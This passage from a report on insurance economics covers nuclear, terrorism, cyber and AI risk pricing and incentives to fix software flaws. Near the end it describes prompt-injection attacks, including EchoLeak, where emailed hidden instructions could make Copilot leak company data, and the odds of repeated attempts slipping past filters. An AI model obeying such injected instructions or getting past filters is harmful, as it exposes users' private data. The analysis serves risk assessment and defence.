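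The overall price level is easier to test. In *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981) calculated the accident rate implied by insurance premiums. One programme charged between $1 million and $1.75 million a year for $300 million of cover against damage to a plant. They subtracted 30% for expenses and assumed that three-quarters of the remainder paid for the largest accidents. At the lower premium, that leaves $525,000 a year, enough to cover one $300 million loss every 571 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The higher premium is enough to cover one every 327 reactor-years.

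Chernick and colleagues used four insurance programmes to estimate how often a reactor would have an accident serious enough to force the owner to shut the plant permanently. After adjusting for factors such as investment income and refunds, they arrived at about one such accident in 400 reactor-years, with a range of one in 200 to one in 750. The government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had put the chance of a core melt at only one in 20,000 reactor-years.

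The government's study was itself a causal model. Its team listed events that could start an accident and traced each through a tree of possible failures. Wood points out in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* that nobody can be sure such a list is complete, and every omission makes the estimate too low.

Trout treats the 1981 premiums as evidence that insurers judged the risk accurately in advance, but the insurers may have based their figure of one in 400 almost entirely on the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, which they had just paid for. By early 1981, US commercial light-water reactors had run for 517 reactor-years with one such accident, or 416 if only the larger plants are counted.

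Premiums from before the accident are a fairer test. Wood describes a calculation that Herbert Denenberg, a former Pennsylvania insurance commissioner, made for a 1973 licensing hearing on the Three Mile Island plant. Insurers were charging $1,000 for each $1 million of cover above $40 million. If 58% of the premium went to claims, they would break even with one accident of that size in about 1,700 reactor-years. For an accident that did about $25 million of damage outside the plant, as Three Mile Island did, Wood infers a rate of one in 1,060 reactor-years from the premiums and one in 33,000 from the government's study. The accident came after roughly 500 reactor-years. The chance of one by then was 38% at the rate inferred from the premiums and 1.5% at the rate inferred from the government's study.

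So the insurers did much better than the government, but possibly by chance. The pools' general manager had said that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per $1 million of cover. The price Denenberg used may have been this minimum charge rather than one based on an estimate of the odds. Wood also notes that the method assumes insurers earn only normal profits and charge nothing extra for bearing risk. If they earn more than that or do charge for bearing risk, the method will overstate how likely they think accidents are.

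Estimates based on later experience fall between the insurers' figure and the government's. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years worldwide. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* uses a broader definition of core damage and gives a rate of one per 1,900 reactor-years up to the end of 2021. Both estimates include foreign designs such as Chernobyl's.

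| Basis of the figure | Kind of accident | Reactor-years per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | Core melt | 20,000 |
| Premiums in 1973, from Wood | Over $40 million of damage outside the plant | 1,700 |
| Premiums in 1981, from Chernick and colleagues | Permanent closure | 400 |
| US record to early 1981, from Chernick and colleagues | Permanent closure | 416 to 517 |
| World record, from Rose and Sweeting | Core melt | 3,704 |
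| World record to 2021, from Visualizing Energy | Core damage | 1,900 |

Worldwide, core melts have been five to nine times less frequent than the 1981 premiums implied and five to eleven times more frequent than the government predicted. For the US alone, the 1981 figure of one core melt per 400 reactor-years looks much too pessimistic. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since then without another core melt, while that rate would have produced about ten.

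The plants may have become safer. In *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident*, Taylor (1992) told the NRC's chairman that near misses had become less dangerous since the 1970s, and attributed much of the improvement to changes made after Three Mile Island. Trout cites this work as support for the insurers' estimate, but Taylor warned that the absolute level of risk was very uncertain and was confident only in the downward trend. An earlier study of near misses, which the NRC (1982) circulated, did come close to the insurers' estimate, at one severe accident in roughly 220 to 590 reactor-years. According to the NRC (1983), the industry's safety institute replied that this rate was thirty times too high.

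The insurers may well have been about right for the reactors of the 1970s but wrong for later ones. They also priced only a limited part of the risk, and have never had to price the full cost of a disaster like Fukushima. Plant owners now buy $500 million of private liability cover, within a wider pool of more than $16 billion, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Trout adds that the insurers' maximum cover has barely grown since 1957 after inflation.

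### Terrorism and pandemics

Before September 2001, US insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. Earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but Trout finds that US insurers hardly reacted to them. The attacks of 11 September cost insurers $32.5 billion. Many stopped covering terrorism or charged far more for it, and the price per dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold.

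Modelling companies began to offer terrorism models, and some evidence suggests that insurers now charge more in sectors at higher risk. Underwriters told Trout that they have little confidence in the models but would rather have them than nothing. Terrorism is harder to model than hurricanes because terrorists can choose another target when one becomes well defended, while storms behave much as they did a century ago. In the US, the federal government also shares very large terrorism losses, so insurers' prices need to cover only part of the risk.

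COVID-19 affected insurers very differently depending on what they sold. Life insurers already used records of past epidemics to simulate years with many extra deaths, and European rules required them to hold capital for such a year. They came through fairly well, though partly by luck, because the disease killed mainly older people, who tend to have less life insurance than working parents.

Insurers that sold business-interruption cover, which replaces income when a firm has to close, suffered heavy losses. They had not expected governments to shut whole sectors for months. Trout notes that many insurers thought their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled against them. A life insurer needed only to estimate how many policyholders would die, while a property insurer also had to predict what governments would do and how judges would interpret its policies.

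### Whether insurers price recognised risks well

Trout concludes that insurers price risks fairly well once they recognise them, even with little data, but fail badly when a risk has never occurred to them. For example, they succeeded with nuclear accidents and with life insurance in a pandemic, but did not foresee the attacks of 2001 or the COVID-19 closures. Trout adds that governments and markets did not foresee those either.

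Identifying which risks insurers had recognised is much easier after the losses have occurred. Property insurers had thought about epidemics, since they believed their policies excluded them. American insurers knew about terrorism and covered it without charging for it. Both groups knew the danger existed but misjudged its size or how it could lead to claims under their policies.

Cyber insurance is a harder case for Trout's argument. Trout attributes the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 to insurers' failure to foresee the pandemic, when the move to remote work gave attackers new openings. But ransomware claims were rising steeply before the pandemic, so insurers were also charging too little for a risk they could already see.

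Trout also points out that two worldwide attacks in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, did not upset cyber insurers' results. NotPetya cost insurers $3 billion, yet the US cyber loss ratio that year was only 32.4%, probably because most of the loss fell outside cyber policies. Three billion dollars is more than US domestic insurers collected in cyber premiums in all of 2020, and much of NotPetya's cost went to property insurers whose policies neither named nor excluded cyberattacks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the industry's concern about such silent cover to that attack. The low loss ratio is therefore weak evidence that cyber insurers had charged enough for a worldwide attack.

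Steady profits are weak evidence that an insurer prices rare catastrophes accurately. An insurer that charges nothing to cover a 1-in-250-year event has a 90% chance of going 25 years without the event happening and exposing the mistake. Trout acknowledges that insurers' profits also depend on limits and exclusions for the worst losses.

Once insurers have identified a risk, they usually charge for it, limit their coverage of it or exclude it, which helps keep them solvent. But the price may still be inaccurate, and it may reward customers too much or too little for reducing the risk.

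### How far cyber catastrophe estimates differ

Trout collects seven estimates of what a cyber catastrophe would cost. They vary enormously, partly because their producers measured different things.

| Year | What the estimate covers | Place | Billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Insured losses, largest probable event | World | £20 |
| 2015 | Economic losses over five years, chosen scenarios | US | $1,024 |
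| 2018 | Economic losses, 1-in-100-year event | World financial sector | $270 to $350 |
| 2019 | Insured losses, chosen scenarios | US | $23.8 |
| 2022 | Insured losses, chosen scenarios | UK | £29 |
| 2023 | Economic losses over five years, chosen scenarios | US | $1,100 |
| 2023 | Insured losses, 1-in-250-year event | US | $30 |

The largest US estimate is 46 times the smallest, but it includes five years of damage to the economy, most of which insurers would not pay for. Trout thinks the estimates might agree to within a factor of ten if they all measured the same thing. The two estimates of insured losses in the US, $23.8 billion and $30 billion, are already close. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, because one is based on chosen scenarios with no stated return period, and modellers who share assumptions can produce similar estimates that are wrong.

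A $30 billion loss would equal about four years of US domestic cyber premium at the 2025 level. But a 1-in-250 annual chance of it adds $120 million a year to expected claims, less than 2% of that premium. An insurer could leave this amount out of its prices, and its loss ratio would look normal until the event happened. If the true chance were ten times higher, the missing amount would be 16% of premium, and it still wouldn't show in the results of a year without the event.

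### What a model of AI losses would need

An AI catastrophe model would need scenarios with yearly probabilities, a map of which insured firms rely on which AI systems, and estimates of the damage to each firm. Policy terms would then determine the insurer's share of the losses. The map matters most for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many companies build their products on. If one fails, thousands of insured firms could make claims at once, a problem insurers call accumulation.

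Scenarios are the most developed part in 2026. Leung and colleagues used public threat lists, mainly from the security organisations OWASP and MITRE, to compare 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. MITRE's list alone contains 84 attack techniques. A modeller could build scenarios from these, such as a prompt injection that works against every product using the same model. But the lists describe how attacks work, so the modeller would still have to estimate how often each might succeed on a large scale.

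Only one of the 55 threats is a failure shared by many insured firms, and Leung and colleagues consider it the clearest new problem for insurers. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon made a similar point to the Financial Times, arguing that insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one company but could not easily price a model provider's mistake that spread to many companies.

The map of who relies on what is less complete. Cyber insurers can detect some suppliers by scanning a firm's systems from outside, but a scan rarely reveals which AI model a product uses, and the firm may not know either. The distribution company might buy scheduling software whose maker sends each request to one foundation model, then switches to another a few months later. An insurer could ask at renewal, but the answer might soon be out of date.

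Damage estimates have the least evidence behind them. Trout cites estimates that the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024, which stopped computers at many firms at once, cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion. That loss could be a reasonable guide to what insurers would pay if an AI model went offline for a day, but a poor one if a model gave subtly wrong answers for six months, because firms would keep using it and the claims might come from their customers.

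Even a good risk model of today's AI systems could become outdated quickly, because developers release new systems every few months. By contrast, hurricane modellers can still learn from a storm in 1926. Nuclear insurers had years to watch each reactor design, but their 1981 figure fitted the next few decades badly.

### A price for $300 million of cover

Suppose an AI developer wants $300 million of cover against a catastrophe that would use up the whole limit. The insurer asks three experts for the yearly odds, and they answer 1 in 50, 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000. If the insurer trusts them equally, the average probability is 0.87% and the expected loss is $2.6 million a year. The most pessimistic estimate accounts for $2 million of this. Averaging the return periods of 50, 200 and 1,000 years instead would give one loss in 417 years and an expected loss of only $720,000 a year, which is wrong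 because it gives almost no weight to the possibility that the pessimist is right.

Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, and that they would probably not offer cover much above $500 million. At those rates, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million, or about 7 to 12 times the expected loss. Ordinary cyber cover typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of its limit. The AI figures come from conversations about a hypothetical product, so they are only a rough guide to what insurers would charge.

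Pessimism about the odds can't explain the whole gap, since even odds of 1 in 50 give an expected loss of only $6 million. Most of the rest is probably the cost of capital. If the insurer has to set aside $200 million in case the catastrophe happens, and its investors want 8% a year more than they could earn safely, that capital costs $16 million a year. With $2.6 million for expected claims and a fifth of the premium for expenses, the price is about $23 million, or 7.8% of the limit.

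If the insurer could spread the risk among many unrelated ones, it might need to set aside only $20 million for this policy, and the price would be about $5 million. But it may not be able to, because several AI developers could have the same kind of flaw, and a failure at one could lead to claims from thousands of its customers. The insurer might also charge more to cover smaller losses and the chance that developers who want the cover know of problems that it doesn't.

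Under Denenberg's method, a price of 6% to 10% would imply one catastrophe every 17 to 29 years. The insurers probably don't expect catastrophes that often. As with the nuclear premiums, much of the price may reflect the capital they have to tie up and how little they know about the risk.

### Why one firm's fix may earn little

The cost of capital also weakens the reward for safety. If the AI developer halved the chance of a catastrophe, expected claims would fall by $1.3 million, but the insurer would still have to set aside much the same capital because the possible loss would be as large as before. Even if the insurer passed on the whole saving, its price would fall by only 7%, from about $23.3 million to $21.6 million. The developer would earn a bigger reduction only if it made the possible loss smaller, or so unlikely that the insurer could hold less capital against it.

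Suppose 1,000 firms that use the developer's model each stand to lose $5 million if it fails, with a 1% chance of failure each year. Each firm adds $50,000 a year to the insurer's expected claims, for a total of $50 million. If the distribution company is one of these firms, repairing its own software won't change the chance that the model fails. The developer could remove the flaw and reduce the insurer's expected claims by up to $50 million a year, but it doesn't pay those firms' premiums.

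The distribution company could still reduce its own loss, for example by keeping staff who can schedule deliveries by hand. If that cut the damage from $5 million to $2 million, its expected claims would fall by $30,000 a year. But an insurer using the sector's average damage would charge it the same as before, even if the total price for all 1,000 firms was right.

American Nuclear Insurers makes up for the missing record of losses by sending engineers to inspect each site. It can afford to because it covers a small number of very large plants, and because no competitor can take a plant's business after the insurer has helped to make the plant safer. An insurer of a few leading AI developers could inspect them in much the same way if they gave it enough access. If it covered 10,000 small firms that use those developers' models, inspecting a firm would often cost more than the firm's premium.

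## When the delay weakens the reason to fix a flaw

Insurers can rarely afford to inspect a small firm closely, so a firm that fixes a flaw may wait years for a lower premium or never get one. Whether this affects its decision to fix the flaw depends on how much the fix costs and how much of any loss from the flaw the firm would bear itself.

### What the firm saves by fixing

A firm that cares only about money will fix a flaw if:

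cost of the fix < saving in retained losses + saving in premiums + saving in uninsured liability + saving in lost business

Each saving is an expected amount. Uninsured liability means damages that the firm would owe and its policy would not pay.

Suppose a retailer uses an AI assistant to handle orders and refunds, and researchers publish a prompt-injection flaw that could make it release customers' data. No patch removes the flaw, but for $30,000 a year the retailer can have staff approve risky actions. This cuts the yearly chance of a $5 million loss, nearly all of it damages owed to customers, from 2% to 1%. Leaving lost business aside, an uninsured retailer saves an average of $50,000 a year (1% of $5 million), so it pays for the approvals.

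If the retailer has insurance with a $500,000 retention and a premium that doesn't depend on the approvals, the approvals save it only $5,000 a year in retained losses, so it doesn't pay for them. The insurer gets the other $45,000 through lower expected claims. The retention alone would give the retailer enough reason to pay for the approvals only if it exceeded $3 million.

The insurer could return some share of its gain, called the pass-through, by lowering the premium. The retailer will pay for the approvals if $5,000 plus that share of $45,000 exceeds $30,000, which requires a pass-through above 56%. Experience rating would return much less. In the earlier example, ten years of a firm's own claims had a credibility of only 9%, and a 9% pass-through would bring the retailer's total saving to about $9,000 a year.

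A late credit has much the same effect as a small one. If the insurer passes on the full $45,000 but only in the fourth of four years, the retailer spends $120,000 on the approvals and saves $65,000 in total, the same as with a 25% pass-through over all four years. If the full credit started in the third year, the retailer would save $110,000, which is still too little. If it started in the second year, the retailer would save $155,000 and would still pay for the approvals.

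If the credit starts in the fourth year and then continues, the retailer breaks even within seven years, or within nine if it discounts future money at 10% a year. But few retailers can expect to run the same AI assistant for that long.

Over four years, delaying the credit to the fourth year leads the retailer to reject fixes costing between $16,250 and $50,000 a year that it would otherwise pay for. The delay makes no difference to very cheap or very expensive fixes, because the retailer would pay for anything below $5,000 a year even with a flat premium and would reject anything above $50,000 a year even without insurance.

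If a breach would also cost the retailer more than $2.5 million in future profit from lost business, the retailer would pay for the approvals whatever its insurer did. Trout expects insurance to improve safety less where customers already punish careless firms, and more where an accident would mainly hurt people who are not customers.

### Firms that never bear the whole loss

Some firms would have too little reason to fix the flaw even without insurance. In each case in the table, the fix costs $30,000 and reduces expected harm by $50,000 a year.

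| Case | Firm's yearly saving | Does it fix the flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance, and the firm can pay the full loss | $50,000 | Yes |
| Insured, flat premium | $5,000 | No |
| Insured, full and immediate pass-through | $50,000 | Yes |
| No insurance, and the firm has only $1 million | $10,000 | No |
| Firm has only $1 million, insured with full pass-through | $50,000 | Yes |
| Uninsured developer whose contracts cap its liability at $200,000 | $2,000 | No |
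| Insured with full pass-through, but $4 million of the harm falls on people who cannot sue | $10,000 | No |

A firm with $1 million in assets is judgment-proof against most of a $5 million claim, because it can't lose more than it has. Well-priced insurance gives such a firm a stronger reason to take care, since the insurer can pay the whole claim and will charge for the risk. But the firm has little reason to buy it, because before the fix the insurer's expected claims are $90,000 a year, while the firm's own expected loss without insurance is only $20,000. A law or a large customer would probably have to require the cover.

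*Can environmental insurance succeed where other strategies fail?* makes this argument about owners of underground fuel tanks. Small firms can escape fines by declaring bankruptcy, and regulators lack the staff to monitor every firm, so insurance may work where fines and safety rules fail. AI developers are much larger than filling stations, but Trout expects that a big enough catastrophe would leave them unable to pay too.

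The developer in the table has used its contracts to leave most of the loss with its customers, and their insurers can't reward the developer for fixing the flaw. It would fix the flaw only if it expected a failure to cost it at least $2.8 million in future profit.

Insurance can do least about harm for which nobody can recover damages in court. If criminals use the retailer's leaked data to defraud strangers, those people may never learn where the data came from. Even a perfectly accurate premium will exclude their losses, because the insurer won't pay for them. Changes in liability law can make premiums reflect some of this harm. For example, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive will treat software as a product from 9 December 2026 (Hinton, 2026, *Half Of Security Leaders Knowingly Leave Critical Flaws Open*).

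### When an exclusion helps

As with the year-2000 bug, an exclusion can restore the incentive to fix the flaw without any estimate of the risk. Suppose the retailer's insurer refuses to pay for data released through the flaw unless staff approve risky actions. Skipping the approvals then adds a 1% chance of an uninsured $5 million loss, which costs the retailer $50,000 a year on average, so it pays for the approvals. Insurers have long used such terms. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* lists provisions in early cyber policies that were meant to reduce moral hazard, including some that denied claims from firms that had let their security lapse.

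The exclusion works only if the retailer believes the insurer can enforce it. If the retailer expects the insurer to succeed in refusing only half of such claims, skipping the approvals costs it $27,500 a year, slightly less than the approvals themselves. The chance of refusal has to exceed 56%, the same threshold as for pass-through, before skipping them costs more. Firms may also misjudge their own compliance. Hinton recounts that the insurer Columbia Casualty went to court in 2015 to avoid paying for a data breach at Cottage Health System, citing among other things the hospital group's statement that it regularly checked and maintained its security patches.

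For the judgment-proof firm, an exclusion is worse than well-priced cover. The firm again saves just $10,000 a year by fixing the flaw, and its victims can recover money only from its $1 million. An exclusion also can't get a firm to repair something outside its control. If the flaw is in a model the retailer rents, and staff approvals don't help, the retailer can only use the model less or look for another supplier. Some insurers have begun to write broad AI exclusions, which will affect many firms in that position.

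### Fuel tanks in Michigan

The best evidence that prices can change behaviour comes from insurance against fuel tank leaks. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, studied what happened when Michigan stopped insuring tank owners at a flat price and made them buy private cover.

In the late 1980s, new federal rules required owners of underground fuel tanks, mostly filling stations, to show that they could pay for leaks. Many owners were small businesses, and cleaning up a large leak could cost them more than all their future profits. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up nearly identical state funds, paid for mainly by a fuel tax. Such funds typically charged owners about $100 a year per tank, whether the tank was new fibreglass or rusting steel. By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and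 kept its fund, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims and required private insurance from July 1995.

Private insurers charged according to risk. At one large insurer in 2004, the yearly premium ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Replacing three 25-year-old tanks a year earlier than planned saved about $3,300 in premiums and cost roughly $2,700, mostly in interest. A fairly small difference in premiums could therefore make early replacement worthwhile.

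Yin and colleagues compared leaks in the three states before and after the change, leaving out 1995 itself.

| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 1.77 |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because of new federal standards for tanks. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more than Illinois's, or 23% of Michigan's original rate. Over eight years, that meant about 3,200 fewer leaks and about $400 million less in cleanup costs.

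About half of the extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout, which removed old tanks faster than those in the other states. The rest came from stations that closed. Michigan didn't lose a larger share of its stations than Illinois, but those it lost had been more prone to leaks.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Michigan started with more leaks and older tanks, so it had more room to improve. If Michigan's rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have ended at 3.50, and the change in insurance would account for about 2,000 avoided leaks instead of 3,200. Only one state made the switch, and the study's margins of error allow for misrecorded leaks but not for other changes in Michigan around 1995. Yin and colleagues want the study repeated in the nine states that later closed their funds.

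The result supports exposure rating much more than pricing from claims. A past leak raised a station's premium by only 10% to 20%, while the age and construction of a tank could change it tenfold. Owners could lower their premium by replacing a tank before it leaked. The study compares two kinds of insurance, so it can't show whether owners would have been more careful without insurance. The result also may not carry over to AI models, which change much faster than steel tanks.

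### Models of security checks

Game theorists have asked whether cyber insurers could get a similar result by checking a firm's security before they offer cover. *Effective Premium Discrimination for Designing Cyber Insurance Policies with Rare Losses* (Khalili, Zhang and Liu, 2019) models a firm whose insurer pays any loss in full. The firm then has no reason to spend on security unless doing so lowers its premium.

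If the insurer simply raises the next premium after a loss, the firm makes no effort to prevent losses once they are rare enough. A likely reason is the size of the surcharge needed. The approvals reduce the retailer's chance of a loss by one percentage point, so a later surcharge would have to be more than $2.5 million to make up the missing $25,000 a year. Few firms would buy insurance on those terms.

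Checking a firm's security first can work if the first spending on security reduces the insurer's expected claims by more than it costs the firm, and if the check is accurate enough. Accuracy matters because a cautious firm dislikes a premium that varies with the inspector's mistakes, so the insurer has to charge it less to compensate. The model also assumes that firms think losses are rarer than their insurer does. For firms that relax after the first check, Khalili and colleagues propose a second check midway through the policy, with a penalty if the score has dropped. Accuracy may be the harder condition to meet, because the five scanning companies that Gallagher Re compared often disagreed about the same firm.

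Even if an insurer could check a firm's security perfectly, insurance might not make the firm safer. In *Designing Cyber Insurance Policies* (Khalili, Naghizadeh and Liu, 2018), a single firm never spends more on security after buying insurance than before. Two connected firms can end up safer, because each had been neglecting the risk it posed to the other. An insurer that covers both can require both to improve, and each benefits from the other's effort.

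*Competitive Cyber-Insurance and Internet Security* reaches more pessimistic conclusions. In its model, an insurance market usually doesn't form when competing insurers can't observe security. When they can observe it perfectly and enforce whatever level they choose, security is still usually worse than without insurance, although the insured firms are better off. Security tends to improve in models with a single insurer that aims to benefit society, so much of the disagreement comes from assumptions about the market.

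Spending less on security is sometimes reasonable. An uninsured retailer might pay $60,000 a year for a fix that saves $50,000 a year on average, because a single $5 million loss would ruin it. Once insured against that loss, it would have good reason to stop paying for the fix. Stopping benefits the retailer and harms no one else, unless some of the damage would fall on outsiders.

No one has fitted these models to real premiums, and observers of the market are mostly unimpressed by what insurers do now. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) finds that most cyber policies encourage firms to manage the consequences of a breach more than to prevent one. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that makes firms safer. Trout replies that insurance can make firms safer where they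 were already taking too little care, as the judgment-proof firm in the table would be.

### Why a firm might prefer not to look

A surcharge for known flaws encourages a firm to fix them but discourages it from looking for them. Suppose the retailer doesn't know whether its assistant has the flaw, and a test that costs $3,000 has a 20% chance of finding it. The test is worth doing for society, because the fix saves $20,000 more than it costs, and a 20% chance of that is worth $4,000. The table shows what the retailer would expect to pay under four pricing rules, on top of a basic premium that is the same either way.

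| Pricing rule | Cost if it doesn't test | Cost if it tests | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat premium | $1,000 | $4,000 | No |
| $45,000 surcharge for a known flaw left open | $1,000 | $9,000 | No |
| $45,000 credit for finding and fixing a flaw | $1,000 | $0 | Yes |
| The same surcharge, plus $9,000 for any firm that hasn't tested | $10,000 | $9,000 | Yes |

Under the second rule, the retailer would fix a flaw that somebody else reported but would rather not know about any others. The last two rules both give it a $1,000 incentive to test. A firm could abuse the credit by collecting it for trivial flaws or for ones it introduced itself. The charge for not testing avoids this, but an insurer that imposes it could lose the customer to a competitor that doesn't.

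Firms may also avoid written evidence for legal reasons. Trout describes cases in which lawyers supplied by insurers after a cyberattack stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, because the findings might have proved negligence. This made the firm harder to sue, but the firm also learned less about how to prevent the next attack. The security company Chainguard, whose survey Hinton reports, warns that a record of a known, unfixed flaw is hard to defend to an insurer or a jury. Chainguard sells software components meant to have fewer flaws, so the warning helps its sales, but a lawyer might well say the same.

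Fuel-tank owners had similar reasons to hide leaks, yet Yin and colleagues think few did. The federal penalty for failing to report a leak was $11,000 a day, while even a 20% surcharge on the highest premium they list for a three-tank station would have been about $1,100 a year. Inspectors visited 30% to 40% of sites in Michigan and Illinois every year, buyers tested the soil before a sale, and insurers could cancel an owner's cover for concealing a leak. The sale of a firm involves no comparable test of its software, and an undiscovered flaw in an AI model may remain undiscovered.

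Basing insurance prices on the number of published flaws would make the problem worse. When researchers at Anthropic used Claude to search for flaws in the Firefox browser, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, asked for all the findings in bulk, received 112 reports and fixed most of the problems in a single release. An insurer that priced this way would have charged Mozilla more because of those reports, and would have favoured a browser that nobody had examined.

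Credits for fast repair avoid that mistake because they depend on how long flaws stay open, not on how many there are. But a firm that never looks for flaws would have no slow repairs on its record and would earn the full credit, so the insurer would need to require regular testing. The retailer would also need a credit of at least $25,000 a year, far more than the roughly $1,000 that Coalition's shrinking retention was worth in the earlier example. A grace period like Chubb's is simpler and doesn't punish a firm for learning about a flaw, but it does nothing about flaws that only the firm knows about.

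Governments can require disclosure, but current rules leave out many flaws. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. As Hinton describes it, the rule doesn't cover flaws that nobody has exploited yet.

### Whether anyone has time to fix the flaws

Better incentives won't help much if firms already want to fix their flaws but lack the people to do it. Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, gives some idea of the size of this problem. The search is part of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with its Mythos model. Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) gave these totals on 2 November.

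| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Most of the gap arises before maintainers hear about a flaw. Outside experts had reviewed only 17% of the findings, and Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate". A higher insurance premium for the firms that use the software would not speed up that review.

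Maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports slower progress, based on Anthropic's detailed ledger, which is separate from the dashboard totals. The ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed, 15 more than in September, while findings had grown by 11,813. But the ledger seems to lag behind actual patching. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, gives a dashboard total of 421 patches in September, and by that count maintainers had released about 208 more in two months. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German review of the dispute, adds that neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

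Some unpatched flaws may not be worth fixing. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, decided that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service did not describe vulnerabilities, and rated six others as low severity. Anthropic's outside reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, but that figure includes real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Many reports are also recent, and patches take time. The 12% is therefore a poor measure of neglect, though it suggests that flaws are being found faster than they are fixed.

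Mozilla's quick work on Firefox suggests that money and staff make a large difference. AI could eventually supply some of the missing labour, and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy is to include a suggested patch with a report when it has one. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two models from earlier in 2026 on six serious, complex flaws. The models seldom closed every known route of attack without also changing how the program behaved. Newer models may do better, but in those tests skilled engineers still had to check the work.

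Open-source maintainers are an extreme case, because most have no cyber premium to adjust. Among firms that do buy insurance, the ability to fix flaws and the incentive to do so both seem to matter. In Chainguard's survey of 1,300 security leaders, 54% said their organisation knowingly left serious flaws open at least sometimes. Smaller companies more often blamed practical limits, such as the difficulty of testing a patch before installing it. At companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, 46% said revenue-generating work took priority over patching, compared with 26% at smaller ones. A premium that reflected open flaws might change that choice at a large company. Money for security tools was less of a problem. Of all respondents, 70% said they could easily get a budget for defences against AI-driven threats, and 39% had bought tools they hadn't put to use.

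A shortage of staff raises the cost in the inequality. If the retailer had to take people off other work to arrange the approvals, the true cost might be $60,000 a year instead of $30,000. Even 100% pass-through would then not be enough, because the fix would cost more than the $50,000 it saves.

An insurer could also pay for the fix itself. Spending the original $30,000 on the retailer's approvals would save it $45,000 a year in expected claims, without waiting for a renewal or estimating a discount. This works less well for shared software. Suppose a $30,000 repair to an open-source library would save cyber insurers a combined $300,000. An insurer with 5% of the market would save only $15,000, less than the repair costs. Trout points out that a fire insurer covering most of a neighbourhood has good reason to invest in fire safety there, but no cyber insurer covers most of the firms that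 rely on a popular library.

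## How today's insurance policies treat AI flaws

An insurer can reward a firm for fixing a flaw only if it knows that the flaw exists, how serious it is and whether the fix worked. For ordinary software, it can start with a CVE number, a severity score and a patch, but many flaws in AI models have none of these. Most insurers have not tried to solve this problem. Their policies either don't mention AI or exclude it, and only a few newer products expressly cover AI failures.

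### Why AI flaws are hard to rate

Even when an AI flaw is well documented, an insurer can have no losses on which to base a price. In June 2025, Microsoft disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office work. An attacker could have emailed hidden instructions to an employee, and Copilot might have followed them and leaked company data. Leung and colleagues class it as a zero-click flaw because the employee would not have had to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and knew of no customer that had lost data.

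EchoLeak had a CVE number, and the fix reached every customer at once. Customers could not make themselves safer by patching quickly, so insurers had no reason to charge any of them more for patching slowly, and a patch-deadline clause like Chubb's would have made no difference. Customers did differ in how much they stood to lose, because some let Copilot read far more documents than others, but a CVE entry does not include that information.

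The fix closed one route of attack but left the underlying weakness. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as a single stream of text, and it has no reliable way to separate them. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to online scams. In the same month, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never be able to eliminate it as they can SQL injection, an older attack that slips commands into a database query. If they are right, an insurer has to estimate how much a precaution reduces the chance of an attack or the damage it causes, rather than treat an AI flaw as either open or closed.

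Leung and colleagues draw on the programmer Simon Willison's account of when prompt injection becomes dangerous. An AI system is open to data theft if it can read private data, read material from strangers and send information out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Filters catch about 95% of known attack patterns. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting through at least once in 14 attempts, and a 99% chance in 90.

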